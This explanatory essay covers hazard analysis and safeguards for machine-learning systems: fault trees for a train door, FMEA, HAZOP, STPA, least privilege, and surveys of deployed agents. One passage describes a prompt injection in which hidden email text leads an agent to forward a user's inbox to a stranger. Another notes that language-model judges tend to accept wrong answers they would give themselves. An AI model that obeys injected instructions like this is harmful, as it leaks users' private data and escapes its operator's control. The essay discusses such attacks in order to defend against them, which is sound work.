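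These studies used exam questions and forecasts, so they don't measure how often two agents at work will fail together, but they are a reason for caution about using one language model to supervise another. When two models give different answers, the system can stop or ask a person, but it has no such signal when both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. A narrow toxicity filter may differ enough from the model that writes email replies to pass Kästner's test of independence, but two general-purpose language models could easily fail it.

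He recommends combining parts that work in different ways, such as radar, LiDAR and thermal cameras, with information from maps. By the same reasoning, the pressure sensor in the train door complements the camera model better than a second camera model would, because it responds to contact whatever the passenger looks like. But extra sensors cost money and use computing power, and the software that combines their readings can also fail.

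### Containment

When a component fails, engineers can keep the failure from spreading to other components, which Kästner calls containment. An aircraft's entertainment system can crash and restart in flight without affecting the controls, because engineers keep the two separate. The US Navy ship *Yorktown* lacked that separation in 1997. Someone entered invalid data into a database, and the resulting division by zero crashed the ship's network and left the ship unable to move for three hours.

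Kästner's chapter treats sandboxes and firewalls as less relevant to models, because a model seldom crashes the software around it. A model's mistakes usually spread when another component acts on a wrong prediction. This view is reasonable for a model that only returns a prediction, but an agent can also carry out actions. The autumn 2025 lecture illustrates the difference with two short programs that handle email.

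One program uses a model to rate each email as 1, 0 or −1, for positive, neutral or negative. Ordinary code replaces any other answer with 0 and counts the ratings for a report. Even if an email contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger and the model follows them, the code reduces the model's output to a single number, so the attacker can change only one rating in a batch of 100 emails.

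The other program is an agent that can read and send email. At each step the model chooses an action, and the code carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The hidden instructions therefore become part of the model's input, and it may then choose to email the stranger. The code takes the recipient and message from the model's output without checking them, so nothing outside the model prevents the leak.

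The slides call the rater "Secure (but Less Useful?)", and it is much less useful, since it cannot answer a question about an email or reply to one. The slides recommend least privilege, which means giving a component only the access it needs. An intermediate design could let the agent read and draft emails but not send them, or have code ask the user to confirm every recipient. The medical test by Hong and her co-authors offers some evidence that narrower tools help even without guardrails. When eight specific tools replaced two general ones for web requests, the share of ordinary tasks with a violation fell from 39% to 23%, although task success also fell from 64% to 59%.

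The email rater's code turns every invalid answer into 0, so if the model failed on all 100 emails, the report would show no positive or negative messages, which would look like an uneventful day. If the code also counted the answers it replaced, the operator could see that the model had stopped working.

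## Finding where safeguards are needed

Safeguards cost money and can get in the way of ordinary use, and engineers can only guard against dangers they have thought of. Kästner therefore borrows several methods of hazard analysis, a structured search for the conditions under which a system can cause harm. None of these methods guarantees that engineers will find every danger, but he considers them better than no analysis or an unstructured brainstorm.

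### A fault tree for the train door

A fault tree starts from one system failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner describes one for a train that traps a passenger in its door. The event at the top must be a failure of the whole system, so a wrong prediction belongs further down, as one possible cause.

The door can trap someone only if they are standing in the doorway and either an operator has overridden its safety systems or the vision system and the pressure sensor have both failed. The vision system can fail because the model's prediction is wrong, the camera is broken or the light is bad. The pressure sensor can fail because it is broken or the software that reads it has crashed.

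An engineer can list the minimal cut sets from the tree. Each is a set of events that together cause the failure, none of which can be left out. This tree has seven, and all of them include a person in the doorway. The table shows the other events in each set and how two design changes affect it.

| Also needed to trap the person | If the door stays open when the software crashes | With a second pressure sensor as well |
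|---|---|---|
| Manual override | No change | No change |
| Wrong prediction, broken sensor | No change | Both sensors must break |
| Broken camera, broken sensor | No change | Both sensors must break |
| Bad light, broken sensor | No change | Both sensors must break |
| Wrong prediction, software crash | Removed | Removed |
| Broken camera, software crash | Removed | Removed |
| Bad light, software crash | Removed | Removed |

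Kästner recommends both changes. Keeping the door open when the software stops responding removes three sets and leaves four. A second sensor then adds an event to three of those four. With both changes, the model can still make mistakes, but a wrong prediction can trap someone only if two sensors are also broken.

The override is now the weak point, since it still needs only one event besides the person in the doorway. The autumn 2025 lecture slides for *Planning for Mistakes* suggest that the operator may have to accept this risk, perhaps reduced by legal threats. Better design could reduce it further, for example by making the override work only after a second member of staff confirms that the doorway is clear, which would add an event to this set too. Such a safeguard is more important now that the software's default has changed, because a crash holds the train at the platform and gives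 staff another reason to use the override.

However, counting events is only a rough guide to safety. If ice on the edge of the door keeps both sensors from registering contact, the second sensor adds no protection, and the tree will not show this unless someone thought of ice. Kästner advises engineers to question their assumptions about the surroundings as well as the software. This example assumes good lighting and careful operators.

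### Why he leaves out the probabilities

Kästner treats a wrong prediction as a basic event, which the fault tree does not break down further. Engineers can speculate about why a model made a mistake, but they can rarely identify the exact cause and can often do little to rule the mistake out.

With physical parts, engineers often assign a probability to each basic event and use these to calculate the probability of the failure at the top. Kästner does not ask his students to do this. Such probabilities are hard to assign to software because it does not fail at random.

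Some invented numbers show how such a calculation can mislead. Suppose a person is in the doorway as the door starts to close. Let *o* be the probability that the override is on, *v* that the vision system misses the person, *s* that a pressure sensor is broken, and *c* that the software reading it has crashed. If these events are independent, the probability of trapping the person is roughly

*o* + *v*(*s* + *c*)

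in the original design, and *o* + *vs*² after both changes. With *o* at 1 in 100,000, *v* at 1 in 1,000, and *s* and *c* at 1 in 10,000 each, the changes lower the risk from 10.2 to 10.0 in a million. That hardly seems worth the price of a second sensor. But if the model never detects wheelchair users, *v* is 1 for them, and the same changes lower their risk from 210 to 10 in a million.

An engineer still has to decide which dangers to deal with first. In *Safety*, Kästner recommends ranking them by likelihood and severity, and says rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are enough. Rough categories avoid false precision, but someone who judges likelihood by the average passenger could still rank dangers to wheelchair users too low.

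### Starting from the parts

Engineers can use a fault tree only to explain a failure that somebody has already identified. To find new failures, they can work forwards from the parts of the system using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list every part, every way it can fail and what would follow, usually in a table that also records how to detect each failure and what to do about it. The method suits machine learning because engineers can always list a wrong prediction as one way the model can fail.

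The door's vision system can miss a person, and the door may then close on them, which is a reason to add a pressure sensor. It can also report a person who isn't there, which keeps the train from leaving and is a reason to let a remote operator override it. But that override is also the weakest point in the fault tree. An engineer who used only one of the two methods could easily miss this conflict, and Kästner suggests alternating between them.

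"Wrong prediction" is too broad an entry in the email program's FMEA table. A suggested reply may be off topic, misspelled, offensive, biased or too slow, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Even a detailed table misses interactions between failures, because FMEA covers one failure at a time.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps people think of failures to put in the table. They combine each part's intended behaviour with guide words such as NO, LESS, LATE and REVERSE. In his lecture, Kästner applies them to a train's emergency brake. LATE could mean that the brake starts two seconds after it should, which adds 40 metres to the stopping distance at 20 metres per second. REVERSE could mean that the train accelerates.

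The same guide words work for email suggestions. LATE might mean that a suggestion appears after the user has begun typing, and REVERSE that it accepts an invitation the user wants to decline. Some combinations make no sense, and others take imagination to interpret. Researchers have proposed more words for machine learning, including PERTURBED and INCOMPLETE, and engineers can also apply the whole list to training data and monitoring. The work grows quickly, since 16 guide words and 20 parts make 320 combinations.

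### Starting from what people could lose

Some harms occur even when no part has failed. Engineers can look for these harms with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work. They first list the stakeholders, what each values and what each could lose. They then identify hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses, and turn each hazard into a requirement.

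In his lecture, Kästner advises students to consider people who never use the system, such as those who live near the train tracks. A resident values sleep, for instance, and could lose it if the train sounds its horn at night whenever it detects a possible obstacle. The horn and the detector may both work as specified, so a list of failed parts would probably not include this problem.

The full method then examines the controls meant to enforce each requirement, which may include training, supervision or regulation as well as software. For each control action, engineers ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For example, if the command to close the doors comes after the command to depart, the train leaves with its doors open. Engineers then ask why such failures might happen and revise the controls.

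STPA has become much more prominent in Kästner's teaching. The spring 2024 version of the lecture, also called *Planning for Mistakes*, taught fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. By autumn 2025, students were expected to learn STPA and fault trees, while FMEA and HAZOP had moved to bonus slides. The newer lecture uses only the early steps of STPA, to identify hazards, and then uses fault trees to find their causes. The book's chapter still presents the three older methods, so a reader who wants his current approach also needs the newer slides.

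Most earlier applications of STPA to machine learning concerned physical machines. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 papers in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) and found that autonomous vehicles were the most common subject. They disagree with Kästner about how detailed the analysis should be. The studies they surveyed all treated a component as the smallest unit, but they want engineers to trace hazards back to data collection and training, and even to individual layers of a neural network. They tried this on an automatic emergency brake. Such detail is more useful for repairing a model than for designing the safeguards around it.

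### The trail app

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried the method on a product that seems harmless, an assistant that recommends hiking trails. It ran inside ChatGPT, looked up trails in an outside database and, as far as they knew, had no safeguards beyond its written instructions and those built into ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate ideas at each step and made the decisions themselves.

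They identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They derived 145 possible losses from this list, then 1,159 hazards from those losses. With the language model's help, they merged the hazards into 50. Some were obvious, such as incorrect information. They said that without the analysis they would not have anticipated others, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

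The language model also suggested 10 to 15 controls for each hazard. The researchers pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent to the use of their data. Their first plan for monitoring was a dashboard. When they examined it as a control, they realised nothing ensured that anyone would look at it, or keep looking once notification fatigue set in. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

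This second look matters because a change meant to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, one of the model's suggestions for improving personalisation was to connect users' social media or fitness accounts. The researchers thought this would be easy to build and might work, but it would also give the app more personal data, which makes the hazard about consent more serious.

This position paper uses a single example to argue that developers can anticipate many harms they later call unforeseeable. A modest version of the claim is convincing, because people often fail to foresee a harm when they haven't looked for it, and a few hours of looking turned up problems worth fixing. But a park ranger would probably have mentioned dangerous conditions and sensitive areas at once, so the researchers' surprise may partly reflect who was taking part. If so, talking to an expert could reveal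 some of the same hazards.

The example does not show how well the method predicts harm. Nobody compared the 50 hazards with later complaints or accidents, or with the results of an ordinary brainstorm. A list that begins with 1,159 entries is also likely to contain almost anything that later goes wrong. A stronger test would be to give analysts only what was known before release about products with known incidents, then check whether the eventual problem appears near the top of their list.

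Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and less than $2, but that excludes the time people spend on the results. If a developer spent one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards, the review would take more than 19 hours and cost about $1,160 at the $60 an hour used earlier for permission prompts. Merging the hazards first saves much of that work but could hide an important one in a vague category. Hong, Timperley and Kästner say that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like bureaucratic paperwork without technical support.

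Expertise is harder to get. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies begin with one or two people and a single threat, and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. A web developer would presumably need longer. Language models can lead beginners through the steps, but Kästner and his co-authors warn that beginners may then produce superficial analyses or rely too heavily on the model. The same approach has since helped to draft the medical agent's rules discussed above, where overlooking a hazard would leave the agent without a rule for it.

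The tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to software that uses a language model to perform STPA. Among other problems, it found that such a tool could email a report with unresolved errors, or that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description. By Kästner's principle, the model that lists the hazards is an unreliable component too. Reviewers may spend some time rejecting a false hazard but not notice that a real one is missing, so people still need to add to the list as well as delete from it.

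### What developers do

Few developers outside traditional safety-critical industries seem to work this way. Direct evidence is scarce because companies seldom show researchers their code. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Kästner, studied open-source software instead in *The Product Beyond the Model*. They began with more than 430,000 code repositories, found 262 finished products that used machine learning, and examined 30 of them for 10 to 15 hours each.

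Five of the 30 products acted automatically on a model's predictions. Two asked the user to confirm, and the other 23 displayed the prediction and left any action to the user. In 21 products, the code used the raw prediction. Among the exceptions, a plant identification app queried a second, online model when the first had low confidence, and a subtitle editor ran extensive checks on text that a model had extracted from images or translated.

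These figures are less alarming than they may look, because displaying a prediction is one of the designs Kästner recommends when mistakes are common, and in 13 products the model supplied only an optional feature. The five automated products are more worrying. Only one checked the model's confidence, and three let users retrain the model, which may prevent later mistakes but does not stop the current one.

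Only one product, a financial forecasting tool, monitored its model. The researchers suspect that open-source developers avoid collecting data out of respect for users' privacy and lack central servers to collect it on. Most of these teams have no systematic way to learn how often their models are wrong, which makes it hard to judge which hazards are likely.

The researchers chose half of the products for their popularity, number of contributors or size and the other half at random, leaving out tools for programmers. They warn against generalising statistically from the sample, which they think resembles the products of start-ups more than those of large technology companies. They saw only public material, so a team may have analysed hazards without publishing the results.

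Newer evidence suggests more caution among developers of language-model products. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent could write bug reports but not change the live system, the kind of restricted access Kästner recommends. Of the 31 respondents who described how they check outputs, 74% relied on people and 42% used rules.

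These teams seem to have arrived at several of Kästner's safeguards because their agents were too unreliable to use without them. The sample favours systems that reached deployment and developers in the researchers' networks, and about half of the agents served a company's own employees, who can more easily spot and report mistakes. The answers date from 2025, and developers have since given some agents more freedom, as the change to Claude Code's permission prompts shows.

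Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed public documentation for 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. They found no documented guardrails for nine and a documented way to pause or stop only 20. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit, and companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25. These numbers are a better measure of disclosure than of safety, because companies may have safeguards they do not describe.

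The index includes 13 products that businesses use to build their own agents. For seven of them, the documentation describes optional guardrails for customers to set up but no sandboxing or containment. This leaves much of the hazard analysis to the customer, who knows what the agent will be used for but, as Staufer and colleagues point out, cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The company that runs the platform cannot foresee every use.
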